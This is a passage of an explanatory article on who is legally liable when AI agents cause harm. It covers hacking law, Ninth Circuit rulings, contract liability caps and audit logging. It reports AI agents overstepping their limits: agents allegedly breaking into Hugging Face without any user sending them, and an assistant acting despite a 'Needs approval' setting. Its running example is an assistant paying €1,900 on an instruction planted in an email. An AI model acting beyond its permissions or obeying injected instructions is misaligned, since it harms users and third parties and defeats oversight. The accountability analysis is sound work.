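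Hacking law raises a different problem because it depends on intention. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm testified that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to agents because it requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may not find anyone who intended the break-in.

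The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, has begun to deal with the easier case, in which somebody sent the agent. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* (2026) calls an August decision about Perplexity's shopping agent a potentially significant early victory for the AI industry. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reported in September that the court treats the person who directs an agent into a password-protected website as the one responsible. That concerns entry to the website, and it doesn't follow that the user is also liable for everything the agent does wrong once inside, though suppliers will probably argue that it does.

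In a harder case, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face, which allegedly involved 700 agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). No customer sent those agents, so OpenAI has no user to share the blame with.

American law has not settled who is responsible when an ordinary assistant causes harm. In June, Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question wide open. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts warn existing law may not cover rogue agents and members of Congress are drafting bills. Leaving the matter to the courts works only if the courts have law to apply and people bring cases, and Marta is unlikely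 to sue over €1,900.

### What the small print can settle

Suppliers use contracts to settle in advance who is accountable. Anthropic, for example, uses the warning in Claude Code's bypass mode to ask users to accept responsibility for unchecked actions. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for American customers required them to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under that cap, someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240.

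The duty to evaluate output made sense for a chatbot that drafts text, but it makes much less sense for an assistant that pays before the user has seen anything. It also conflicts with marketing that invites people to leave the assistant running. A supplier that switches off approval prompts by default but relies on a clause requiring human review expects customers to check actions that its product is designed to let them leave unchecked.

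Such terms also have legal limits. EU courts can refuse to enforce a clause that unfairly restricts a consumer's rights, although business customers have less protection. And a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If Marta's assistant sends a client's medical details to the wrong address, the client has not agreed to any cap and can claim the whole loss from Marta's employer. The employer's contract with the supplier may then let it recover almost none of that money.

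### What a record has to contain

These rules help little if nobody can establish what happened. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a federal standard in practice, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits the system enforced. Brinsa compares this to a chain of custody, the paperwork that tracks evidence from a crime scene to a court. For Marta's payment, a useful record would make it possible to answer five questions.

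| Question | What to record | Why it matters for the €1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the permission? | The person, the date, the exact wording, and whether it was a choice or a default | Separates Marta's decisions from her employer's and the supplier's |
| What did the user see? | The prompt as displayed, and how long it was on screen | Shows whether she could have known that the payee was new |
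| What did the assistant act on? | Her request, the email, and the versions of the model and its instructions | Shows that the instruction to pay came from a stranger |
| What ran? | The tool call and its result, as logged by the payment service, and the reviewer's decision | Doesn't depend on the assistant's own account |
| Who could have stopped it? | Alerts, who received them and when, and which controls they had | Identifies anyone who had both a warning and the power to act |

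Most current logs record what ran better than they record what the user saw, which is often what the dispute is about. The Claude chatbot created an email draft for Michael and Roesner despite a "Needs approval" setting. If an assistant made a payment in the same way, a supplier that stored only the setting would conclude that the user had approved it.

The supplier usually holds the logs and may have to pay for any harm, so it has a reason to record or disclose little. The new product liability rules partly correct this by putting a supplier that withholds evidence at a disadvantage in court, but only for the kinds of harm they cover. Marta's employer could ask in its contract for its own copy of the logs, and the payment service's log provides an independent check.

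Complete records create a privacy risk, because a log of everything the assistant read is a second copy of Marta's mailbox, which her employer could search and a thief could steal. The supplier can reduce the risk by storing a digital fingerprint of each email instead of its text, which would prove later that a message Marta produces is the one the assistant read. It could also delete routine entries after some months and keep those for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders for as long as someone could still bring a claim.

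Even with a good log, people can dispute who is accountable. If the log shows that the payment prompt was on Marta's screen for 0.8 seconds before she clicked "Yes", she almost certainly didn't read it. Her bank would call that careless, but she could answer that the supplier built a button that let her approve a €1,900 payment in under a second.
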